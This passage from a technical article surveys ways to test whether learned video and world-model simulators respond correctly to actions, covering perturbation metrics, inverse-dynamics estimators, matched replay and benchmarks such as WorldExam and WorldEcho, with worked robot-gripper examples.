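Size mattered little in these two tasks, but it may matter in others. Contact creates thresholds, so a grasp still succeeds when shifted by a few millimetres but fails when shifted by a few centimetres. Testing sizes on both sides of the threshold is more informative than testing many sizes on one side.

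### Do far-fetched actions matter?

One objection is that a simulator only needs to be accurate for the actions a policy will take. If no policy ever swings the robot arm behind its base, errors there do no harm, and an average score over random actions could make a useful simulator look bad.

The objection is right about averages, and testers should report each kind of action separately. But policies stray further from expert behaviour than the objection implies. A small error takes the arm to a position that no expert visited, and the policy's next action starts from there. A policy in training also changes with each update. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a policy tried to pick up a cup and empty it. Its actions did not move the cup in the physics simulator, but the learned simulator showed a successful lift and pour. The policy chose these actions itself, so nobody could dismiss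 them as far-fetched.

Planning widens the range of actions further. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, the planner tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds before choosing one. The agent never carries out most of these 9,000 sequences, but the simulator still has to rank them correctly, because the planner can choose a bad sequence if the simulator wrongly predicts a good result.

How much each kind of action matters therefore depends on what the simulator is used for. If it is used to judge one fixed policy, that policy's own actions matter most, and the others help to explain errors. A simulator used for planning or training has to handle a much broader set of actions.

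### A test set for the gripper

For the gripper and the cup, a modest test could use 20 starting images from held-out recordings and 20 action sequences for each:

| Test action | Sequences per start | True result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded grasp | 1 | The cup rises |
| Grasp shifted slightly, with the fingers still on either side of the cup | 4 | The cup rises |
| Grasp shifted so that one finger comes down on the rim | 4 | The cup slides or tips, depending on the contact |
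| Grasp recorded when the cup stood 5 cm further left | 2 | The gripper comes up empty and the cup stays |
| Sequences from the policy under test | 4 | Known only from replay |
| Random movements within reach | 4 | The arm moves and the cup stays, unless the arm touches it |
| Hold still with the gripper open | 1 | Nothing moves |

The slight shifts check for the opposite fault, a simulator that drops the cup after any change. A tester who has a physics simulator can replay all 400 sequences in it. Without one, it is best to start with the recorded grasp, the clean miss and the command to hold still, because a recording already shows the result of the grasp and the correct results of the other two are obvious.

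## Changing the action and measuring whether the prediction changes

The cheapest test of a learned simulator needs no robot, no physics engine and no record of the true outcome. The tester gives the simulator one history with two different actions and measures how far apart the two predictions are. For the gripper and the cup, the steps are:

1. Take a starting history from a held-out recording, such as the arm poised above the cup.
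2. Run the simulator twice with the same action and the same random noise. The outputs should be identical. If they differ, the difference shows how much the hardware and software vary by themselves.
3. Keep the history and replace "close around the cup" with "close beside the cup".
4. Measure the distance between the two predictions in pixels, in the features of an image network or in the positions of tracked objects.
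5. Measure the same distance between predictions that share an action but use different noise.
6. Repeat for many histories, and report the approach, the grasp and the lift separately, since a model may respond in one phase and not in another.

If the predictions never change, the simulator does not use the action. If they do change, the size of the change has to be compared with some scale, and the published measures differ mainly in the scale they use.

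### Comparing each prediction with the recorded future

The oldest measure in current use comes from Genie. Bruce and colleagues compared two predictions with the true frame xₜ and subtracted one score from the other:

ΔₜPSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂′ₜ)

Here x̂ₜ is the prediction from the actions Genie inferred from the true video, x̂′ₜ is the prediction from random actions, and t is 4. The difference in PSNR equals 10 · log₁₀(MSE′/MSE). Genie scored 1.91 on platform games, so random actions typically raised the squared error by about 55%. A version that inferred its actions from compressed frames scored 1.33, although its FVD was slightly better (38.8 against 40.1).

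Any hints about the background in Genie's inferred actions also raise this score, although they give a player no extra control.

When the actions are recorded, testers usually replace them with the action sequence from another clip. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), this raised the pixel error by 62 to 102% on familiar kinds of clip but only by 20 to 26% on unfamiliar ones. The models may rely less on the action in unfamiliar settings. However, the substitute actions for the unfamiliar clips came from a clip of the same task, so they may have been more similar to the originals.

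Gan and colleagues use the cosine similarity between vectors in their Minecraft test, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way:

Δₖ = cos(ẑₖ, zₖ) − cos(ẑ⁰ₖ, zₖ)

The vector zₖ encodes the true frame k steps ahead, ẑₖ is the prediction from the recorded actions, and ẑ⁰ₖ is the prediction from zeros. The baseline is LeWorldModel (LeWM), a JEPA model. At step 31, the results were:

| Model | Recorded actions | All zeros | Gap |
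|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, 3-frame history | 0.239 | 0.244 | −0.005 |
| LeWM, 32-frame history | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.001 |
| LeWM, 32-frame history and multi-step training | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.002 |
| Variant with a trainable network that recovers the action | 0.698 | 0.106 | 0.592 |
| ActSWM | 0.923 | 0.163 | 0.760 |

The similarity of 0.972 in the third row is high, but zeros give almost the same figure. ActSWM's reported 380-fold advantage is 0.760 divided by 0.002, a divisor so small that rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 300 to 500. ActSWM's gap is only 28% larger than that of the variant in the fourth row.

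Two predictions can differ even when the gap between their similarities to the truth is small. Vectors with cosine similarities of 0.972 and 0.970 to the truth, for example, can point up to 28 degrees away from each other. Measuring the distance between the predictions directly avoids this ambiguity.

### Comparing the predictions with each other

For AnyGoal, Nam and colleagues average the distance over a fixed set A of nine substitute actions:

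S(s) = (1/|A|) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖₂, summed over every a′ in A

Here a is the recorded action in situation s, and φ is the model's internal representation of its prediction. They computed this score in LeWM.

The score depends partly on which action the expert took. Suppose a model responds equally well in every situation, and the substitute actions form a grid with −1, 0 and 1 on each axis. If the recorded action is (0, 0), its average distance to the grid is 1.07. If it is (1, 1), the average is 1.63. The model then appears about 50% more sensitive in the second situation, although it responds equally well in both. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes a measure that reduces this problem by dividing the change in the outcome by the size of the change in the action. The survey also suggests reporting the share of action changes that produce any detectable change in outcome.

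Distances between internal vectors have no natural unit, so Subramanian divides them by how much the vectors vary across the validation data. Subramanian also adds a control that shifts the current state's vector in a random direction, by about as much as the action should change the next state's vector. If a model's prediction changes after this shift but hardly changes when the action does, the model's weak response is specific to the action.

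*Magic-W0* (2026) takes its unit from the other scenes in a batch. The model predicts features of the world while it generates a robot's actions. The test swaps one sample's action for another's, keeps the observation, instruction and robot state, and reuses the same noise samples:

D = (average change after the swap) / (average distance between different samples)

A value of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and 1 means that it changed the output as much as moving to a different sample. Because the model works on partly noisy actions, the test covers several noise levels:

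| Predicted feature | D, least noise in the action | D, most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the future scene | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 3D motion | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Current 3D geometry | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The swap also raised the error in the predicted future scene by 73.5% at the lowest noise level. At the highest, the increase was 8.0%, which was within the variation between batches. The test used only 24 observation times, in six batches of four.

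The response weakens as noise hides the action, as it should in a model that uses the action. The last row is less reassuring than *Magic-W0* suggests. Current geometry describes the scene before the robot acts, so a correct model would predict the same geometry for every action and D would be 0. The measured D is 0.26, about 70% of the value for motion. Some of the measured response therefore comes from the action disturbing the model's output, rather than from the model predicting the action's consequences.

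### Separating the effect of the action from random variation

Most video simulators are diffusion models. *StressDream* (2026) points out that all the randomness in such a model comes from the initial noise, so the noise determines which video appears. Two runs with the same action but different noise may show a cup sliding left in one video and right in the other. A tester who changes the noise along with the action will therefore measure a positive distance between the videos even if the model ignores actions.

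One remedy is to share the noise between the two runs. *SelfWAM* (2026) does this with a score from WorldArena, a benchmark, which takes the average dissimilarity between the videos for different actions:

S = average of (1 − cos(fᵢ, fⱼ)) over all pairs of videos i and j

The vector fᵢ summarises video i using CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. A model without an action input scored 0.0000, as it must when the noise is the same, and SelfWAM scored 0.0184. SelfWAM's low score is hard to interpret because the robot, table and background are the same in every video and probably dominate the CLIP summary.

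Using the same noise for both actions shows whether the action affects the output, but not whether it changes the probability of each outcome. For example, if a nudged cup is equally likely to fall left or right under both actions, changing the action may still switch the fall from left to right in a particular video. Sharing noise is also less effective in models that sample one token at a time, because once one token differs, the same random numbers can lead to unrelated continuations.

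The other remedy is to generate several videos per action with independent noise and subtract the variation within each action. For predictions X and X′ under one action and Y and Y′ under another, a standard statistic called the energy distance does this:

2 · E[d(X, Y)] − E[d(X, X′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

E denotes an average over noise, and d is the Euclidean distance between predictions. If the average distance is 0.30 between actions and 0.28 within each action, the result is 2 × 0.30 − 0.28 − 0.28 = 0.04, so most of the 0.30 was noise. To check whether 0.04 could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the action labels among videos from the same history and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large.

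Genie's measure subtracts one error from the other, so a model that ignores actions scores zero on average, although noise can still put the score for a single pair of videos well above or below zero.

A judge can also provide a test that allows for noise. For each of 100 starting images, the tester tosses a coin to choose between "close around the cup" and "close beside the cup", generates one video, and asks a person or a vision-language model which action produced it. If the simulator ignores the action, the judge can only guess, however much the videos vary. The chance of 60 or more correct answers is then

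P(X ≥ 60) = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ for k = 60 to 100 ≈ 0.028

so 60 correct answers have a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. This is fair evidence of some response but not of a strong one, since the judge's true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 50 to 70%. If the true accuracy is 60%, a test with 100 videos and a 5% threshold will miss the effect nearly four times in ten. The 100 videos should come from 100 different starts, because ten videos from each of ten starts contain less independent evidence.

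The judge's score also gives some information about direction, because the judge may get far fewer than 50 right if a simulator consistently moves the gripper the wrong way. A two-sided test would count this as a response, while the one-sided test would not. The two-sided p-value for 60 correct answers is about 0.06.

### AnyGoal: sensitivity, prediction and planning

Nam and colleagues made the broadest comparison between action sensitivity and performance on new tasks. They trained models on four ordinary tasks and tested them on eight variants, with 400 episodes for each variant:

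- In TwoRoom, an agent passes through a gap between two rooms. In the variant, it follows a triangular route.
- In Push-T, the block-pushing task, the variants are to avoid the block, to place it across the target in the opposite orientation, and to push it away from the target.
- In Insert-Peg, an arm puts a peg in a slot. The variants are to move around without touching the peg and to pull it out.
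- In Cube, an arm picks up a cube and places it. The variants are to move between points without touching the cube and to grasp it by opposite edges.

Five models worked from images. LeWM, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM are JEPA models, and DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. Three other predictors received the true positions and angles instead of images, which shows whether a failure comes from predicting motion or from interpreting the image.

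In all four environments, as already described for Push-T, the model was less sensitive to the action where the task strongly constrained the expert. Examples include states where experts headed for the gap in TwoRoom and where the arm was low over the table in Cube. This is consistent with the argument that a model can fit such data without using the action. But the walls beside the gap and the table under the arm also block some movements, so the correct response may be smaller there too. Applying the same nine actions in the physics simulator and dividing the model's response by the true one would separate the two explanations.

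The next table compares LeWM with a predictor of the same design that received the true state. The error column gives that predictor's error five environment steps ahead, relative to the ordinary task. The other columns give the percentage of episodes that succeeded when a planner used the model to choose actions.

| Task | Object contact | Relative error, true state | Planning, true state | Planning, LeWM | Planning, best image model |
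|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | No | 1 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Triangular route | No | 0.05 | 100 | 81 | 100 |
| Push-T | Yes | 1 | 93 | 85 | 85 |
| Avoid the block | No | 1.2 | 100 | 27 | 85 |
| Place it across the target | Yes | 476 | 71 | 46 | 46 |
| Push it away | Yes | 52 | 81 | 57 | 57 |
| Insert-Peg | Yes | 1 | 74 | 27 | 70 |
| Avoid the peg | No | 1.5 | 92 | 28 | 74 |
| Pull the peg out | Yes | 54 | 17 | 6 | 24 |
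| Cube | Yes | 1 | 30 | 31 | 73 |
| Move without touching the cube | No | 14 | 95 | 7 | 89 |
| Grasp by opposite edges | Yes | 940 | 19 | 27 | 55 |

With the true state, the error grew far more on most tasks that required contact. The largest increase was about 1,200-fold, at 25 steps in a second predictor. So better vision alone would not solve the problem.

These ratios can mislead because the starting errors were so small. The third predictor's error on the edge grasp fell to 0.58 times its value on the ordinary Cube task, but its error on the ordinary task was already more than 900 times that of the predictor in the table. Both predictors did badly on the edge grasp, with absolute errors of about 0.03 and 0.05.

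Nam and colleagues open with LeWM's failure to avoid the block. Judging by the planning results, the main cause was probably how LeWM represented the image for the planner, rather than a failure to predict the motion. A predictor of the same design succeeded every time when given the true positions, and LeWM's own prediction error was only 42% higher than on Push-T. Sensorimotor World Model, which is trained so that the action can be recovered from successive states, succeeded in 85% of episodes on both tasks. However, it also received one past frame while the others received three, so the comparison does not show which difference helped.

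Access to the true state did not always improve planning. On Cube, the three true-state predictors succeeded in 21 to 30% of episodes, while the best image model succeeded in 73%. The planner minimizes the distance between the predicted state and the goal. Nam and colleagues suggest that this distance can be a better guide when measured in a learned representation than in raw positions and angles.

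Planning scores are noisy too. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports that one model's success rate on Cube ranged from 58 to 84% when only the evaluation seed changed, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Nam and colleagues average over three seeds, which would reduce that deviation to about 8 points. LeWM's drop from 31 to 27% on the edge grasp could easily be chance, but its drop from 85 to 27% on avoiding the block is too large to be.

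### When the size of the change misleads

A model's prediction can change a lot when the action changes and still be wrong. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a model that moves an object left whenever the real object would move right. If a push of size u moves the real object by βu and the model's object by −βu, the two responses are equal in size, so no measure of distance between predictions can distinguish them. The covariance between push and movement can distinguish them because its sign reverses, but computing the correct sign requires recordings of what real pushes did.

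A small change in the prediction can be correct, for example when a robot's gripper opens or closes a metre away from a cup. Low sensitivity is evidence of a fault only where the action should matter, so the test set needs pairs of actions with clearly different consequences.

The distance may also come only from the robot's own movement, with the cup rising in both videos. Masking the robot out of both videos before measuring the distance helps if the mask also covers the robot's shadow, but tracking the cup is more direct.

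*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that could be adapted to actions. It alters the starting image instead of the action, for example by sliding a box towards the edge of a table in equal steps, only one of which makes it fall. The score is how often the predicted outcome changes on that step minus how often it changes on the others. A vision-language model that answered from the same images scored 0.46 (61% minus 15%). The video models scored between −0.07 and 0.07, none distinguishable from zero.

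For the gripper, the tester would shift the grasp sideways in equal steps, from a secure hold to a complete miss. Because each step moves the arm the same distance, the arm's movement alone cannot explain why the predicted outcome for the cup changes at one step and not at the others.

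## Recovering the action from the generated video

A second kind of test checks whether the prediction changes in the right direction, again without a record of the true outcome. The tester estimates the motion in the generated video and compares it with the command. If the command was to close the gripper 5 cm left of the cup but the video shows it closing around the cup, the simulator did not follow the command.

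The estimator receives the video but not the command. It is often an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action or motion that produced a sequence of observations. Inferring an action is easier than predicting video. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) explains that such a model receives frames from before and after the action, and that an action contains far fewer numbers than a video, so a limited amount of labelled data can be enough. But the estimator's errors also affect the simulator's score, so a tester has to know how large those errors are.

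### Driving: the path of the car

Early tests of driving simulators relied on unpublished estimators. Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024), in *ACT-BENCH*, built an open benchmark of 2,286 pairs, each consisting of a short real clip and a path for the car to follow. The paths fall into nine categories, such as curving left, stopping and accelerating. The simulator continues the clip for 4.4 seconds, and a neural network then names the manoeuvre and estimates the car's position at each moment. One score is the share of videos in which the estimated manoeuvre matches the commanded one. Another is the average distance between the estimated positions τ̂ₜ and the commanded positions τₜ:

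ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖τ̂ₜ − τₜ‖₂

Arai and colleagues compared their own model, Terra, with Vista, the leading open model at the time. The last column gives the estimator's results on real clips.

| | Vista | Terra | Estimator on real clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre matched | 30.72% | 44.11% | 94.03% |
| Average path error | 4.50 m | 3.98 m | 0.81 m |
| Error at the end of the path | 8.66 m | 8.21 m | 1.59 m |

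A simulator that ignored its commands and drove straight at constant speed would match about 24% of the pairs, so Vista's 31% is a weak result. Terra's lead may come partly from its interface, which accepts a new path at every frame, while Vista's accepts one per round of generation. On curves, Vista had a slightly lower average path error than Terra even though it drove nearly straight, so path error alone would not have shown that Terra steered better.

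The estimator's 94% probably overstates its accuracy. Arai and colleagues drew the validation clips at random from overlapping four-second windows, so the training set probably contained near-copies of many validation clips. The estimator also has no class for lane shifts because they were too rare in its training data, but 307 of the benchmark's pairs include a lane-shift command. If those pairs count towards the match rate, even a perfect simulator could reach only 87%.

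### Games and navigation: key presses and camera paths

In a game, the estimator can infer which key the player pressed. *MultiWorld* (2026) reports the accuracy of these guesses for a multiplayer game. For robot arms, whose actions are continuous, it reports 100 × (1 − MSE) for the recovered actions. This second score can be high even for a simulator that ignores actions. For example, if the actions have a variance of 0.05, recovering the average action every time scores 95.

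When actions move the viewpoint, software can reconstruct the camera's path from the geometry of the scene. *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test 14 models on 4,900 samples. In 4,000 of them, the command is one of 81 combinations of a movement and a rotation. Another 200 send the camera out and back to test memory, and 700 use recorded camera paths. For the combined commands, the accuracy of the camera's direction ranged from 0.50 for NVIDIA Cosmos to 0.75 for HY-World 1.5. CogVideoX-I2V had the steadiest brightness of any model but scored only 0.60 on direction.

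For the recorded paths, Fang and colleagues also ran the estimator on the real videos and compared the two estimates to cancel the estimator's error. This cancels only errors that occur in both videos, not errors caused by distortions in the generated frames. AC3D scored highest on this measure (0.91) but came sixth of the seven models in its group on the combined commands. It may follow familiar camera paths better than unusual combinations, although the two scores also measure different things.

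Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldExam*, went further and repeated their measurements with a second estimator. WorldExam has 1,474 cases and covers 20 models, which take camera paths, key-like actions or written instructions as their commands. Its camera score combines a position error eₜ with a rotation error eᵣ in degrees:

S = 100 · √(max(0, 1 − eₜ/0.5) · max(0, 1 − eᵣ/15))

A single moving camera does not reveal absolute distances, so Yang and colleagues rescale the estimated path to fit the commanded one before measuring eₜ. The score therefore tests the direction and timing of a movement but not its length.

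Changing the estimator raised the average score of the six models that take camera paths only from 63 to 64, but it lowered the average of the seven language-driven models from 52 to 39. The score of Google's Veo 3.1 dropped from 40.83 to 21.27, almost entirely because the second estimator measured a larger position error in the same videos. The order of the language-driven models changed little, so these scores are more reliable for ranking models than for judging how well any one model follows commands.

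### Robots: the path of the hand

For a robot arm, the estimator recovers the position and orientation of the hand, and sometimes how far the gripper is open. An inverse dynamics model estimates these from a sequence of frames. KineBench, a benchmark described in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026), instead extracts the hand's pose from individual frames. An estimator that uses one frame at a time cannot fill in an unclear position based on how the hand usually moves.

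Recorded commands alone are a weak test here too, because a simulator that only continues the scene does well on them. *Action Forcing* (2026) therefore compares the response to recorded commands with the response to the same commands with their signs reversed, on which such a simulator does badly. *GreenWAM* (2026) takes one held-out recording for each of six robot families and multiplies the commanded displacement by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The generated motion grew with the command on every robot.

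A tester can measure how strongly the simulator responds by plotting the estimated motion against the commanded motion and fitting a line. A slope of 1 means that the motion changes by the same amount as the command, and a slope of 0 means that it does not respond. The plot is worth keeping because a single slope can hide the point where the response levels off. In *Action Forcing*, the response to steering was roughly linear, but the response to the throttle levelled off outside the range of the training data.

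A low slope can also result from an error in the test. Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, found that the published test code for Navigation World Models, a simulator for mobile robots, encoded actions differently from the training code. The two encodings differed in their frame of reference, a constant offset and how they handled angles. Correcting the inputs without retraining the model raised the slope for turning from 0.74 to 0.97. The two encodings agree on the first block of predicted motion, so a short check would have missed the problem. Testers should confirm that their commands reach the model in the form it was trained on before attributing a low slope to the model.

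### Precise control in an unresponsive world

Correct motion of the controlled body does not show that the rest of the scene is correct. Arai and colleagues describe a video in which the simulator's own car was commanded to slow down and stop, and the car in front stopped too. The estimated path of the simulator's own car could still be perfect in such a video.

WorldExam tests control of the subject separately from the consequences of its actions. To test control, software tracks a person, animal, vehicle or robot through the video and reconstructs its 3D path. Four other tasks give a simple command, usually to move in one direction, without stating its consequences. The subject may walk onto stairs, into an object or towards other people, or it may set off a physical process such as a fall. Software scores movement over stairs and other terrain by comparing the subject's height with the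 ground's. A vision-language model, GPT-5.5, scores the remaining tasks by checking ten frames against a list of expected events.

| Task | WorldPlay (actions) | LingBot-World (actions) | Average of seven language-driven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject control | 49.75 | 55.47 | 32.1 |
| Terrain | 27.49 | 24.33 | 52.3 |
| Objects | 33.75 | 25.94 | 55.8 |
| Other people and agents | 51.40 | 60.37 | 74.4 |
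| Physical processes | 26.91 | 33.43 | 51.7 |

The two action-driven models move the subject more precisely than any of the language-driven ones, but they often leave the object it touches unchanged or let the subject pass through it. They also do worse than the language-driven models on terrain, even though a video there scores zero if the subject fails to move as commanded, which should favour the action-driven models.

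The action input itself is less clearly the cause of the action-driven models' low scores. Only two of these models could control a visible subject reliably enough to be included. Some language-driven models are commercial systems that rewrite the instruction before generating the video, and the rewritten text may state the expected reaction. Kling 2.5, a language-driven model, scored only 27.70 on objects, about as low as the two action-driven models. The scores GPT-5.5 assigned had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human annotators overall, but 0.70 for social reactions.

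### A simulator that checks itself

Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, use one network as both simulator and estimator. In its forward mode the network predicts frames from actions, and in its inverse mode it recovers actions from frames, with the same weights. They trained it on 381 hours of a robot clearing tables. During a rollout, the network generates frames for a block of actions, recovers the actions âᵢ from the first l = 16 steps and compares them with the commands aᵢ:

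U = (1/l) Σ ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖₂

The rollout stops if U exceeds 0.02, a threshold that Tseng and colleagues chose on 30 held-out episodes. This stopped about 5% of rollouts.

They then compared the success rates of seven policies in the simulator with their success rates on a real robot. The correlation was 0.929 with the full method, 0.871 without early stopping and 0.842 without training in the inverse mode. Each correlation is based on 21 success rates, three for each policy. Even if all 21 were independent, the 95% interval around 0.871 would be about 0.70 to 0.95, so the benefit of early stopping is plausible but not firmly established. A stricter threshold of 0.01 stopped 10% of rollouts. It raised the correlation from 0.870 to 0.902 on an unfamiliar task but lowered it from 0.984 to 0.941 on the familiar one, apparently because it stopped many good rollouts early.

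A model can detect some of its own faults by checking its videos. The inverse mode does not receive the command as input, so if the forward mode produces the usual motion in response to an unusual command, the recovered action should differ from the commanded one. But both modes learned from the same recordings, and their errors may match outside those recordings. For example, if the forward mode moves the hand 3 cm on a command of 5 cm, and the inverse mode recovers 5 cm from that motion, U is zero even though the video is wrong. A video in which a cup rises untouched can also pass, because the recovered action describes only the hand and gripper.

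Tseng and colleagues treat U as a rough indicator of reliability, not as a calibrated probability of error. The check can miss a lot. About 95% of rollouts passed it, yet on average across four categories of outcome, only 56% of closed-loop rollouts ended the same way as the matching real attempt. Some of that disagreement may be chance, since real attempts vary too. An estimator with separate weights and different training data would be a more independent check. It loses that independence if developers use its output as a reward when training the simulator, because the simulator may then learn to produce videos that score well with the estimator.

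### How the estimate can mislead

An inverse dynamics model combines what the video shows with what it learned about typical behaviour:

p(a | video) ∝ p(video | a) · π(a)

Here π(a) is how often action a occurred in that situation in the estimator's training data. Suppose experts closed the gripper around the cup 98% of the time and beside it 2% of the time. If the fingertips are too blurred to tell which happened, the estimator gives "around" a probability of 98%. Even if the video is 10 times as likely under "beside" as under "around", the odds are 0.98 to 0.20 in favour of "around", a probability of 83%. A simulator that correctly shows the gripper closing beside the cup therefore gets a bad score, while an ambiguous video counts as a match if the command was to close around it, as experts usually did. *Agentic World Modeling* notes that the errors of inverse models accumulate at the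 edges of the data, where reliable labels matter most.

Sometimes the action cannot be recovered from the video, because several actions may have similar outcomes, as Zhu points out. If the gripper is already pressed against the table, commands to lower it by 1 cm and by 3 cm look much the same. In a correct video the table stops the gripper, so the recovered motion matches neither command. Comparing the recovered motion with the command is therefore fair only when nothing blocks the movement.

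Distorted frames cause further errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* gives an example in which retouching only the cracks in a tree trunk led an inverse model to infer the wrong action. A low score may therefore reflect a visual flaw rather than a wrong movement, though the paper presents this sensitivity as a strength. Methods based on geometry also become unreliable when generated objects deform, because they generally assume a rigid scene. Apon and colleagues estimated motion by matching visual features between frames, which worked on 83% of real pairs but only 12 to 17% of generated ones. A score computed from the few generated pairs that work may describe only the clearest videos.

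### Testing the estimator first

The main safeguard is to test the estimator on real videos of off-expert actions whose motion is known before using it on generated ones. Chen and colleagues did the equivalent in a physics simulator. Their inverse dynamics model had an average error of 3.28 mm in position and 1.42° in rotation across all 1,750 reference videos, including those of off-expert actions. That is accurate enough to detect a grasp that is 5 cm off target, but not a slip of 2 mm.

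These test videos need to include sufficiently varied actions. Apon and colleagues required the slope of estimated against true forward motion to lie between 0.8 and 1.2, but their inverse model's slope was only 0.69 on real frames. The robot moved about 1 m in nearly every interval, with a standard deviation of 13 cm, so the data may have been too uniform for any estimator to pass. It helps to compare the estimator with a baseline that always reports the average action. If the estimator barely beats this baseline on off-expert videos, its estimates cannot show whether a simulator follows off-expert actions.

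Testers should also keep difficult videos in the test set. *PoseDiff* (2025) excluded generated videos with ambiguous or physically inconsistent motion when it measured how often its recovered actions succeeded. This is reasonable for comparing estimators, but the resulting success rate is little evidence of how well an estimator will do on a simulator's full output.

Testing an estimator on real videos does not reveal errors that it makes only on generated frames. The inverse model of Apon and colleagues was 0.35 m less accurate on generated frames than on real ones, and they could not tell how much of the difference came from the estimator and how much from the simulator. For a robot arm, people can mark the gripper's position in a sample of generated frames and compare their marks with the estimates. The sample should include frames for which the estimator returned no estimate.

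## Comparing the prediction with the true consequences

To find out what should have happened to the cup, a tester has to carry out the alternative action from the same starting state and watch the result. The tester can't learn this by comparing two predictions or by comparing the robot's motion with its command.

### Resetting the environment

This method is called matched replay. For the gripper and the cup, the steps are:

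1. Save the full state of the environment just before the grasp, along with the camera image.
2. Close the gripper around the cup and record what follows.
3. Restore the saved state, close the gripper beside the cup and record again.
4. Give the learned simulator the saved image with each action, and compare each prediction with the matching recording.

The saved state has to include more than positions. Subramanian also copied the velocity and deformation of every particle in a simulator of soft objects. A tester can confirm that resets work by replaying a recorded action and checking that the result is the same. Subramanian replayed all 2,000 episodes, and all 393 million pixel values matched. An earlier replay on a Linux machine did not match exactly, so running every replay on the same system is safest.

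Nobody can restore a real table this exactly. A person can put the cup back to within a few millimetres, but that difference can change the outcome when a grasp barely succeeds or fails. Matched replay therefore usually needs a conventional physics simulator. Software environments are an exception. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) runs each of a computer-using agent's candidate actions in its own virtual machine, restored from the same snapshot, so the reference outcomes come from the real software.

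For robots and cars, taking the "true" outcome from a physics simulator makes the test less realistic. That outcome is only as accurate as the simulator's handling of friction, contact and soft materials. Physics simulators are weak at soft materials, which is one reason people build learned simulators. Developers also have to adapt the learned simulator to the physics simulator's images. Chen and colleagues gave each model 40,000 further training updates before testing it, so their scores are for the adapted models, which may behave differently from versions trained for a real robot.

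### Scoring the change that an action makes

A tester who has both replays can compare the predicted change with the true change, for example by dividing the size of the first by the size of the second. On the image pairs with the largest visible differences, the median ratio was only about 7% for one of Subramanian's two trained models and 15% for the other. This ratio does not show whether the predicted change is in the right direction.

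The Action Perturbation metric (AP) of Gaggar and colleagues measures errors of size and direction together:

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the true state after the altered action minus the true state after the original action, and Δ̂ is the same difference between the two predictions. Suppose that altering the action should leave the cup 2 cm further to the right:

| Predicted shift | AP |
|---|---|
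| 2 cm to the right | 0 |
| 1.5 cm to the right | 0.25 |
| None (the action is ignored) | 1 |
| 4 cm to the right | 1 |
| 2 cm to the left | 2 |

A model that ignores the action and a model that doubles its effect both score 1, so also reporting the size of the predicted change helps distinguish them. Ordinary accuracy is still needed, because an error that is the same under both actions cancels in the subtraction. For example, a model that places the cup 3 cm too far left under both actions can have an AP of 0.

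The ratio becomes unstable when the true change is tiny. Gaggar and colleagues therefore weight each pair of actions by the size of its true change, which cancels the individual denominators:

AP = Σ ‖Δ̂ᵢ − Δᵢ‖ / Σ ‖Δᵢ‖

This is the total error divided by the total true change, so a cup that moves when it should have stayed still also raises the score.

A single score for the whole scene can hide a model's failure to move an object. Suppose the hand should move 2 cm and the cup 1 cm. A model that moves the hand perfectly but doesn't move the cup has an AP of 1/√5, or about 0.45, for the whole scene and 1 for the cup alone. Gaggar and colleagues suggest that scoring the robot and object separately may be useful, but their published figures combine the two.

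### What the metric added in two tasks

The model that Gaggar and colleagues retrained with and without noise in the expert's actions, as described earlier, belongs to TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model of compressed states. They also trained a third version on an even sweep of the workspace, again with 100,000 interactions. With eight altered actions from each of 86 states on 50 trajectories, each task gave 34,400 comparisons. These are the results five steps ahead, for a perturbation of size 0.2:

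| Training data | AP, cube pushing | State error, cube pushing | AP, peg insertion | State error, peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.72 | 0.039 | 1.39 | 0.154 |
| Expert with noise | 0.62 | 0.033 | 0.75 | 0.120 |
| Even sweep | 2.28 | 0.135 | 1.53 | 0.218 |
| Reference: perfect dynamics | 0.37 | – | 0.19 | – |

In Gaggar and colleagues' summary, noise improved AP by about 16% in cube pushing and lowered the state error by about 15%, so the state error alone would have shown nearly the same improvement. In the other case, AP improved by about 48% and the state error fell by about 22%.

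AP was more informative in peg insertion. The expert-trained model predicted the effect of an altered action worse (1.39) than a model that ignored the alteration (1), while the noise-trained model predicted it better (0.75) than that baseline. The state errors do not show this difference.

The even sweep covered the most space but produced the worst model. Gaggar and colleagues suggest that 100,000 interactions were too few when spread so thinly.

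### WorldEcho

Gaggar and colleagues could read the state from TD-MPC2's internal vector. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, WorldEcho, tests simulators that generate video. Each of its 1,750 queries has starting images, an instruction and an action sequence of one of the kinds described earlier. RoboTwin, a physics simulator of two-armed robots, replays the sequence from the same start to produce the reference video. The benchmark keeps failed attempts.

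A generated video first has to pass four visual checks:

- **Image quality.** A network that rates images must give at least 0.33.
- **Smooth motion.** A score based on how well a second network can reconstruct frames from their neighbours must reach 0.45.
- **Visible hands.** A tracker or an object detector must find the robot's hands in enough frames.
- **Intact arms.** A vision-language model must find no blurred, broken or vanishing arm.

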